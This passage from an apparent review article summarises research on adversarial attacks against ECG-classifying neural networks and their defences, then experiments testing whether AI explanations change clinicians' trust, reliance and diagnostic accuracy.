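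For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack was designed to make the network label them "normal", an error that could leave a patient at risk of stroke untreated. For the other three classes, any wrong label counted as a success. The attack changed the label for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. This figure covers errors across all four classes, although Medical Xpress (2020) reported it as normal ECGs being mistaken for atrial fibrillation in 74% of cases.

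Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered tracings. On average, they judged that both tracings in a pair belonged to the same class in 246.5 cases, so the alteration would have changed a human diagnosis only 1.4% of the time. In another test, they tried to pick out the altered tracing from each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with the standard attack and 62% with the smooth one. Guessing would give 50%, so the experts could sometimes detect the smooth changes when they were looking for them and had the original for comparison, which a doctor in a clinic would not have.

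The experiment involved one network, one ECG lead and two clinicians, and the attackers had full access to the model. It shows that a good ECG classifier can have this weakness, but the 74% figure is not an estimate for any product.

Han and colleagues also tested whether their examples were isolated cases. They took one altered recording, added random noise, smoothed the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. The network got all 1,000 wrong. Splicing the left half of one altered recording to the right half of another produced further errors. Their conclusion that adversarial examples are not rare and Finlayson and colleagues' statement that such patterns almost never occur by chance can both be true. In the invented model, once the aligned change has taken the score to −3, random noise of the same size moves it by only 0.11 and cannot bring it back. Noise is just as unlikely to take an unaltered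 recording to −3.

### From stored files to live signals

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) also argue in *ECGadv* that attacks designed for photographs do not transfer directly to ECGs, because people are more sensitive to the shape of a line than to small differences in shade. They measure how visible an attack is by the variance of the differences between neighbouring points of the added signal. A constant shift of the whole tracing scores zero because it leaves the shape unchanged.

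Chen, Huang and colleagues attacked a different network trained on the same PhysioNet data, again with full access to its weights, and tried to produce a specific wrong label each time. Using their smoothness measure, they succeeded in almost every attempt for all 12 combinations of true and target label. Three cardiologists then classified 12 original tracings and 36 altered ones in random order, and gave every altered tracing the same label as its original. They noticed some of the changes but thought the instrument might have caused them. They judged the rhythm mostly from the spacing of the peaks, which the attack had not changed.

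All this assumes that the attacker can edit a stored recording. An attacker who interferes while the machine is recording has to add a signal without knowing when the recording will start or exactly what the heartbeats will look like, and the machine's filters may remove part of the signal. Chen, Huang and colleagues simulated these conditions. They designed each added signal on one recording, filtered it, shifted it by random amounts, and added it to 100 other recordings of the same class. The signals still produced the intended error more than 97% of the time for every combination of class and intended error. The success rate mostly fell when the signal covered less of the recording. The cardiologists saw only examples of edited stored recordings, so the study does not show whether recordings with these signals would look normal to them. The team did not test the signals on a person because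 it lacked the equipment.

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tested an attack on a physical recorder and found that it worked much less often than in simulation. They attacked a network that classifies heartbeats one at a time. In simulation, one added signal made the network classify a heartbeat as a premature beat from the upper part of the heart 65.4% of the time, and another made it classify one as a premature beat from the ventricles 56.2% of the time. The team then injected these signals into a recorder attached to a healthy volunteer. Each two-minute trial included 40 injections, and on average only three to five of them produced the intended false beat.

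Even without an attack, the network wrongly detected an average of 11.6 premature beats of the first kind per trial. The attack raised this to 16.4, so it added fewer errors than the network already made. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the injected signals were prominent enough to make an ECG specialist suspicious on looking at the tracing. Their target differed from that of Chen, Huang and colleagues, so the gap between 97% and about 10% cannot all be attributed to the move from simulation to hardware. The gap is still a good reason not to treat simulated success rates as forecasts of success on hardware.

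### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the best-established defence. At every step, the developer attacks the current version of the network and trains it on the altered recordings with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of the worst penalty an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training because finding the inner maximum takes many gradient calculations for every recording. Han and colleagues add that it protects only against the kinds of attack the developer included.

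Wiedeman and Wang compared it with an approach that needs less computation, an ensemble of networks that have different weaknesses. In an ordinary ensemble, networks trained separately tend to rely on the same fragile patterns, so one attack can fool them together. They penalised the networks during training if one network's internal features could predict another's, and gave different networks different frequency bands of the ECG. The penalty added about 10 minutes to each network's training time of nearly six hours. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without a smooth attack of moderate strength. The attack strengths for the two datasets are on different scales.

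| Ensemble | One lead, unaltered | One lead, attacked | Twelve leads, unaltered | Twelve leads, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 3.3 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 21.8 |
| Diverse features | 85.6 | 3.9 | 80.3 | 5.6 |

Adversarial training made networks that read single-lead ECGs much more resistant to attack, with almost no loss of accuracy. With twelve leads, it lowered accuracy on unaltered ECGs by 22 percentage points, which hospitals are unlikely to accept in exchange for protection against a hypothetical attacker. Wiedeman and Wang think the networks were too small to learn the more complicated boundaries that twelve leads require.

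The attacks fooled the diverse ensemble as badly as the ordinary one, but its networks disagreed more when they were wrong, which software can use as a warning. Wiedeman and Wang scored how often each ensemble was either right and confident or wrong and unsure, averaged over different cut-offs for confidence. Under the attacks in the table, the diverse ensemble scored about 66% on both datasets, compared with 19% and 33% for the ordinary one. But on unaltered twelve-lead recordings it scored 71.5% against the ordinary ensemble's 77.9%, so it was more often either unsure about a correct answer or confident in a wrong one. The method is useful only if a clinician is available to read the doubtful recordings.

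Neither approach comes with a guarantee. Certified smoothing does, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved. The software makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and reports the label that most copies receive. Let p be a cautious lower estimate of the share of copies with the winning label. If p is above one half, then no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

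R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the procedure, including the option to abstain when the vote is too close. The guarantee can fail only if p was overestimated, and the user sets the limit on that risk.

R limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each voltage. In the invented example, changing each of 3,000 voltages by 10 microvolts gives a total of √3,000 × 10, or about 548 microvolts. To withstand every change of that size with p = 0.99, a network would need to work with noise of about 235 microvolts on every reading, which is more than the height of most P waves. A stronger guarantee requires more noise, which hides more of the ECG. Running the network on many copies of each recording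 also takes time, a drawback for continuous monitoring.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences on the twelve-lead ECGs of PTB-XL. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that are correct. Every method scored close to 0.80 on unaltered recordings. Under smooth attack the scores were:

| Defence | F1 under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.532 |
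| Ordinary smoothing of the signal | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoising method | 0.384 |
| Certified smoothing | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same type of attack | 0.712 |

Cleaning up the signal beforehand either did not help or made things worse, presumably because a smooth attack does not look like noise. Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy here. These ECGs also had twelve leads, so the heavy loss that Wiedeman and Wang found is not inevitable. Adversarial training also had the advantage of preparing the model for the attack used in the test.

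Jia and Liao's own method, CPR, trains a network to separate the P wave, QRS complex and T wave from everything else in the recording and to base the diagnosis on those waves. CPR runs once per recording, so it is faster than certified smoothing, but the two are equal only in this test. Jia and Liao's mathematical argument covers changes outside the waves, but an attacker can also alter the waves themselves.

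Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) applies this limit only to the final classifier, whose output can never change by more than its input does. The network also uses adversarial training and a method for suppressing the internal signals that attacks tend to exploit. It scored 91.0% for single heartbeats and 83.0% for twelve-lead recordings on a measure that multiplies ordinary accuracy by average accuracy across a range of attack strengths. The system as a whole has no guarantee, because earlier layers can still turn a tiny change in the ECG into a large change in the classifier's input.

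### Who would attack, and with what access

Finlayson and colleagues think money is the most likely motive for these attacks. US insurers use machine learning to help decide which claims to pay, and doctors and hospitals already adjust what they submit. Some of these adjustments are fraud, such as billing for a more expensive service than the patient received, but others are harder to judge. For instance, the Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, which insurers would probably refuse to pay for.

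Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier confirms melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first submit photographs of other patients' moles, then, once the insurer learned to detect that, make invisible changes to the right patient's photograph. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a company altering the images or wearable recordings taken after treatment in a drug trial, and a doctor wording a record so that an algorithm will approve opioids for a patient who badly needs them. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that a cardiologist might alter ECG recordings to get past an insurer's checks.

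In most of these cases, the target is software that acts for an insurer or regulator, and the person who supplies the data wants it to be wrong, whereas a cardiologist using AI-ECG to diagnose a patient usually wants an accurate result. Ono and colleagues consider, as possible attackers, patients who want to hide an arrhythmia, hospital staff who want to bill for unnecessary procedures, and manufacturers of monitoring equipment. They conclude that their attack would require hospital staff with access to both the recorder and the details of the network. Han's team also acknowledged, according to Medical Xpress, that an attacker would need direct access to the device's data, which is unlikely in the real world.

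Someone with that much access often has easier options, such as changing the written report or substituting another person's ECG. Chen, Huang and colleagues reply that ECGs are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so a hospital could catch a substitution by comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings. An adversarial change would preserve the patient's own pattern, but this gives the attacker an advantage only where someone makes the comparison.

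As a simple countermeasure, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the recorder calculate and store a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, at the moment of capture. Recalculating the hash later and comparing it with the stored one would reveal any editing, whether or not the network was vulnerable. This check would not detect an attack like Ono's, which alters the signal before the recorder digitises it.

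Human readers are also a defence when the finding is visible on the tracing. The clinicians in Han's and Chen's studies diagnosed the altered tracings correctly, so a doctor who checked a label of "normal" against the tracing would probably notice the atrial fibrillation. A doctor can't check for a weak heart pump this way, so a false all-clear would probably go unnoticed.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The ECG attacks described here were all laboratory demonstrations, and in 2024 Wiedeman and Wang still based their warning about fraud on Finlayson's argument rather than on an actual case. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because an undetected attack would not be reported.

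Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) answers "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether these attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. Finlayson worried more about changes in the patient population, bias and overdiagnosis. He thought people were unlikely to use the attacks to hurt patients, since hackers had known for more than a decade how to attack pacemakers and few seemed motivated to do it. The policy paper was meant partly to inform, because senior people at hospitals and insurers who were investing heavily in machine learning generally did not know that adversarial examples existed.

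### Ordinary noise and new equipment

ECG recordings often contain accidental noise. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, list typical sources by frequency: tremor at 3 to 12 Hz, muscle activity at 12 to 50 Hz and 100 to 150 Hz, and moving electrodes at 50 to 100 Hz. Unlike an adversarial attack, this noise is not designed to exploit a network's weak points. It also affects human readers, as *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* points out, so a doctor can often see that a recording is poor and repeat it, whereas an adversarial example looks like a good recording.

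Developers can prepare for ordinary noise by adding it to the training data. *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* describes a network trained this way that detected weak pumping of the heart from noisy single-lead recordings with an AUC of 0.87. This result is useful for choosing smartwatch software, but it doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, for the reason the invented model illustrates.

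New equipment is a different problem because it can change every recording in the same way. Some networks still perform well. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that models developed on ECGs from GE's data system also worked on those from another vendor's. *From wrist to heart* describes a network trained on a single lead from more than 3 million hospital ECGs. On 24,808 recordings from a portable device, its AUC was 0.94 for first-degree atrioventricular block and at least 0.91 for two kinds of premature beat.

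Other models fail without any attacker, and a hospital is much more likely to encounter this kind of failure than an adversarial attack. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compared eight general-purpose ECG models when each received only a single lead. On one set of recordings, three models had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.96, while the other five ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.71. On a broader set of diagnoses from PTB-XL, the best model reached only 0.76. The review *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, which covers evidence up to May 2026, warns that the very high accuracies reported on public datasets may overstate how well software works in clinics.

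The two problems may share a cause. Wiedeman and Wang argue that a network that tiny changes can fool must be relying on patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data but have no medical meaning. A new machine might disturb those patterns by accident. Random noise almost never lines up with a network's weights, but a new filter alters every recording systematically, so it is more likely to do harm. On this view, adversarial tests can help show what a network depends on, even if nobody ever attacks it. Yang and colleagues used adversarial training to try to detect weak heart pumping in children when a hospital has few recordings to learn from. They report competitive performance with 10% of their training data, particularly in some groups such as children with pacemakers.

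### Whether readable features make a model sturdier

Han and colleagues argue that if fragile networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to a cardiologist, a model restricted to meaningful features should be harder to fool. People classify rhythms by coarse features, such as the time between beats and the shape of the P wave, which small changes to the voltages barely affect. A change of 10 microvolts can barely shift the timing of a spike 1,000 microvolts tall, so a program that measures the time between beats would get almost the same numbers before and after the attack. The P wave gives less protection because it is much smaller.

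A simple formula does not by itself protect a model from these attacks. Finlayson and colleagues note that researchers have fooled essentially every type of model they have studied, including logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. The invented model is a logistic regression. Anyone could follow its arithmetic, but it weights 3,000 raw voltages equally, and an attacker can exploit them all. A weighted sum of heart rate and three intervals would have only four inputs, and changing any of them much would require a visible change to the ECG. The protection comes from using a few features that are hard to change, which are also the features that doctors understand.

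That protection weakens when a neural network extracts the features. In a concept bottleneck model, an attacker can target the network that decides whether the P wave is present, even if the formula that turns "P wave present" into a diagnosis is clear. FactorECG's encoder is also a neural network, so its readable factors do not protect it from this kind of attack.

In a small direct test, Jia and Liao restricted an ordinary network to the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. Its F1 score under attack was 0.533, compared with 0.532 for the unrestricted network, and it did slightly worse on unaltered recordings. Restricting a network to the relevant parts of the ECG evidently does not determine what it learns from them. The complete CPR method did better, but its training also includes altered recordings, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the use of physiology.

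Finlayson and colleagues mention that defences against these attacks sometimes make a model easier to explain but less accurate. A network that has to ignore tiny changes in the input must rely on larger ones, which people are more likely to recognise. If the two are linked in this way, a hospital might have to give up some accuracy to make a model either harder to attack or easier to explain, but improving one could partly improve the other.

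### Changing the explanation instead of the answer

A saliency map would not help a doctor detect an attack on the invented model. The gradient of that model's score is the list of weights, which is the same for every recording, so a map based on it would look identical before and after the attack flipped the answer.

In a neural network the gradient varies from one recording to the next, which creates the opposite problem. A small change δ moves the score S and the map E by approximately:

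change in S ≈ Σ E_i δ_i

change in E ≈ Hδ

H is the table of second derivatives, which measure how each gradient changes with each voltage. To keep the answer the same, an attacker needs a δ that makes the first sum close to zero. With 3,000 voltages, this rules out only one direction in 3,000, so the attacker can choose whichever of the rest distorts the map most. In networks that replace negative values with zero, the gradient changes partly in jumps, but an attacker can exploit those too.

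Babic's and Adebayo's teams mentioned manipulated explanations of images, but the same mathematics applies to ECG voltages. Someone who wanted a false diagnosis to pass review could try to produce both the wrong label and a map that appears to support it, such as one that highlights the ST segment for a heart attack that did not happen. To detect this, a reviewer would need to know what the untampered map should look like, but Arends and colleagues found that equally accurate ECG networks produce different maps of the same recording even without tampering.

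## Experiments on whether explanations change clinicians' trust and accuracy

An explanation, even a faithful one, helps a patient only if it changes what the clinician does. Researchers test this by showing clinicians cases with a model's answer, with and without an explanation. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers measure four different things and sometimes treat one as a substitute for another.

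### Four outcomes and the right comparison

Besides trust and reliance, these studies measure confidence, which is how sure clinicians feel about their own diagnosis, and accuracy, which is whether that diagnosis is right. Suppose software labels an ECG "atrial fibrillation" and highlights part of the tracing. The highlighting might make a cardiologist more confident in a diagnosis they had already made, without changing reliance or accuracy. Or it might lead them to accept a wrong label, raising reliance and confidence but lowering accuracy.

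To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare the model with and without the explanation. Some studies instead compare an explained model with no model. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted outcomes for patients with lung cancer, first unaided and then with a model and Shapley-based explanations. Their sensitivity for one outcome rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but the predictions alone might have produced the same increase.

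### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured all four outcomes in the same people. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician used ultrasound images of fetal heads to estimate how far along each pregnancy was. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study participants had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

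Each participant completed three stages at least 24 hours apart, with 65 images in each. They worked without the model in the first stage, saw its estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The model was adapted from the prototype network that Chen, Li and colleagues had used to classify birds, and the explanation showed the most important prototypes. Four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, so the explanation omitted some of the computation.

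| Average result | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimates cut the average error by a third. Adding explanations cut it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance. With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those ten changes imply a 95% confidence interval for the average change from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit.

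Explanations did not significantly change participants' trust or reliance. Confidence rose by only 0.06 points, and participants were doing the task for the third time. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the increase.

Participants reacted very differently to the explanations, which the averages don't show. One said that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. The participant whose error grew most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion.

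Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error. But they gave these ratings after the last stage, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use this result to decide who should see explanations.

Participants also became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 afterwards. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether the explanations caused the fall. But it is the opposite of what one would expect if explanations overcame clinicians' reluctance.

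### Measuring appropriate reliance

More reliance on the model is an improvement only if the model's estimate is more accurate than the clinician's. Nicolson's team therefore classified each answer by whether the clinician's second estimate moved closer to the model's, and whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first. They counted reliance as appropriate if both or neither was true.

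Suppose that a fetus is really 200 days old and the clinician's first estimate is 180, an error of 20 days:

| Model's estimate | Clinician's second estimate | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 190 | Appropriate reliance: moved towards a better estimate |
| 195 | 180 | Under-reliance: ignored a better estimate |
| 240 | 180 | Appropriate reliance: ignored a worse estimate |
| 240 | 190 | Over-reliance: moved towards a worse estimate |

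In the last row, the clinician's error falls from 20 days to 10, but the answer still counts as over-reliance. The measure depends on whether following the model was justified, and a clinician who follows a bad estimate can still get closer to the right answer by luck.

It also treats a shift of one day like complete acceptance. A second measure, the weight of advice, captures the size of the shift:

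weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

In the first row of the example, this is (180 − 190) / (180 − 195), or 0.67. A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate.

In the experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. Someone who followed the model blindly would therefore have scored well on appropriate reliance, so a high score does not prove good judgement.

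### A deliberately biased model

Accepting a model's output without question is more dangerous when the model has learned something false. An explanation might expose the error, such as a model's reliance on the word "portable" on X-rays. A randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, tested whether clinicians would notice.

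The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged two cases without AI, six with it, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

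Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the team had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. For the age-biased model, they highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered such explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

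Participants were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy then changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations may have given slight protection, but not enough to be a safeguard. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

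This result weakens the case for relying on clinicians to notice when a model relies on the wrong features, because the maps did reveal the problem. The result does not show why the clinicians failed to act on the maps. They may have ignored them, or not understood that colour over the bones meant the model was using the bones. Radiologists might have done better. Participants also saw only a few cases from each kind of model, so they had little chance to learn which predictions to doubt.

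### Melanoma, X-rays and drug doses

Explanations have done better when they were built around clinicians' own terms. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a model to detect features that dermatologists use to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, such as black dots near the edge. If the model found at least two features of melanoma, it diagnosed melanoma. The explanation named the features and outlined them on the image. The 116 clinicians in the experiment diagnosed images first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with the explanation as well.

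The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when an explanation was added. Only the improvement from adding the diagnosis was statistically significant. Fifty-two clinicians did better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

Chanda and colleagues also report that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but the scores in the article imply increases of only about 3.5% each, from about 6.72 to 6.95 for average trust and from about 7.52 to 7.78 for average confidence. The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which gives great weight to low starting scores. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%. The increases were still statistically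 significant.

Explanations also made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the model, raising agreement from 77.1% to 79.5% of images. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The second increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped clinicians reject wrong answers.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later experiment with eye tracking, did find that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, by 2.8 percentage points over the model alone. The two studies do not really conflict, because the earlier one's p-value implies a range of effects from about a 1-point loss to nearly a 3-point gain. In the later study, dermatologists' eyes also stopped on more points when they disagreed with the software, which suggests that disagreement took more mental effort.

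Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped doctors who were not radiologists to review chest X-rays (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). They gave 223 physicians eight cases with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and analysed six of the cases. The explanations were arrows pointing to the relevant area on half of the X-rays. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant, perhaps because they had little room for improvement. Confidence hardly changed in either group.

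This experiment tested ideal explanations. A senior radiologist had drawn the arrows, though the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI. Every suggested diagnosis was correct, so "accuracy" meant agreeing with the advice. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which used the same cases, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice, and arrows might have made this more common. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, because participants saw only correct diagnostic advice.

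*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on reliance when there is no agreed right answer. In it, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation plus the patient variables that had influenced it most.

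Compared with no advice, the AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The dose of the other drug shifted by the same amount with or without an explanation. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely.

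That last finding seems to contradict Nicolson's, but the two studies compared ratings of the explanations with different outcomes. In the ultrasound study, people who liked the explanations became more accurate. Among the intensive care doctors, liking them was not associated with greater reliance, and the researchers could not measure accuracy. The ultrasound study also had only ten participants, so its correlation might not recur in a larger group.

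### How many studies found more trust

Two systematic reviews tally the results of these experiments. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies published by March 2023. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers 51 imaging studies found by November 2025. Not all of the 51 measured every outcome. The reviews may include some of the same studies, so adding their totals together could count those studies twice.

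| Outcome and review | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Trust or confidence, 2026 review | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy, 2026 review | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model may be wrong, 2026 review | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of these studies were not randomised trials. Of the five positive results in the older review, one came from asking 295 Taiwanese physicians about their attitudes to explainable AI, and another from a survey of radiographers' perceptions. One of the three studies that found no effect included only two physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

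The 2026 review has similar problems. Its studies had a median of ten clinicians, and many had no comparison group. The reviewers rated 31 of them at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They also counted some benefits of AI as benefits of explanation. For example, they listed a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans as a positive result for accuracy. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The maps added less than a percentage point, which was not significant.

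The better studies are also less favourable than the totals suggest. In one study with a low risk of bias, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the output harder to understand, left trust unchanged and reduced accuracy. In another, 45 physicians in an emergency department used a highly accurate AI with Grad-CAM heat maps during real work, but did not change their diagnoses.

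Studies usually find that clinicians trust a model more, or at least say they do, when its output comes with an explanation. The evidence that explanations improve decisions is much weaker, and only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians' decisions safer when the model may be wrong.

### Evidence from ECGs

The ECG literature offers similar but less direct evidence. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, usability studies suggest that clinicians find saliency maps and similar displays "somewhat helpful". These displays reassure them but seldom change how they manage patients. In the terms used here, the displays affect confidence more than reliance. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, argue that technical tests like those of Arends and colleagues do not show whether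 an explanation meaningfully helps clinicians make decisions.

Information from patients' records can also improve ECG reading. In *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, doctors read 50 ECGs, then read them again two weeks later with software that extracted relevant details from the patients' records. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.2%, although senior doctors did not improve. The study did not test explanations of a network's output, but it suggests that a less experienced doctor who is unsure about a tracing may benefit more from the patient's history than from another visualization of the same ECG.

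### Why the results differ

The effect of expertise depends on how much interpretation an explanation requires. Gaube's arrows needed little, and only doctors without specialist training clearly benefited from them. The melanoma explanations used technical terms for patterns in the skin. With these, more experienced clinicians tended to gain slightly more, while a group who rarely used a dermatoscope, the instrument that produces magnified images of the skin, had the largest drop in accuracy. Among the intensive care doctors, years of experience were not clearly related to how closely they followed the AI.

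Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

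The model's accuracy can also determine whether an explanation appears to work. Suppose that explanations simply make clinicians more willing to agree with a yes-or-no diagnosis, by *a* percentage points, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right a fraction *p* of the time, the clinicians' accuracy changes by:

a × p − a × (1 − p) = a × (2p − 1)

With *a* = 5 and a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 3 points, although the explanations have not helped anyone tell good advice from bad. If researchers show only correct advice, accuracy rises by 5 points. If the model is right 40% of the time, accuracy falls by 1 point. An experiment can therefore show gains from explanations that only make clinicians more likely to agree with the model. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to report agreement with right and wrong advice separately,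 as Chanda's team did.

Clinicians also seem to respond better when an explanation resembles their own reasoning. The prototypes puzzled several of Nicolson's participants. One complained that the highlighted boxes sometimes bore no relation to the test image, and that the model analysed areas too full of artefacts for a person to assess. None of them had used heat maps to analyse images before. Some of the intensive care doctors found the variables in the AI's explanations physiologically implausible. In a study of prostate scans included in the 2026 review, radiologists trusted the model less after seeing maps that located lesions poorly.

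However, the direct evidence for this idea is weak. Chanda and colleagues measured how far the features the model named overlapped with those the clinician had chosen earlier. For images where the clinician and model agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more, with trust averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the model and 4.80 when they did not.

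A preference for familiar reasons is a further obstacle for software that detects weak heart pumping from an ECG, because cardiologists have no visual method of their own for recognizing it there. The ultrasound experiment was roughly similar, since its participants also had to judge something they had not learned to see. The model was much more accurate than the participants, some of whom found its reasons confusing.

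### Small samples and artificial tasks

A study with ten clinicians can detect a large effect, such as the benefit of seeing a good model's estimate, but it will usually miss one as small as Chanda's follow-up found. Some studies appear more precise than they are because they count images instead of people. The melanoma study tested trust on 1,714 images but accuracy on 116 clinicians, which made it easier to find a significant change in trust. Ratings from the same clinician tend to be similar, so 1,714 of them provide less information than 1,714 independent ratings would.

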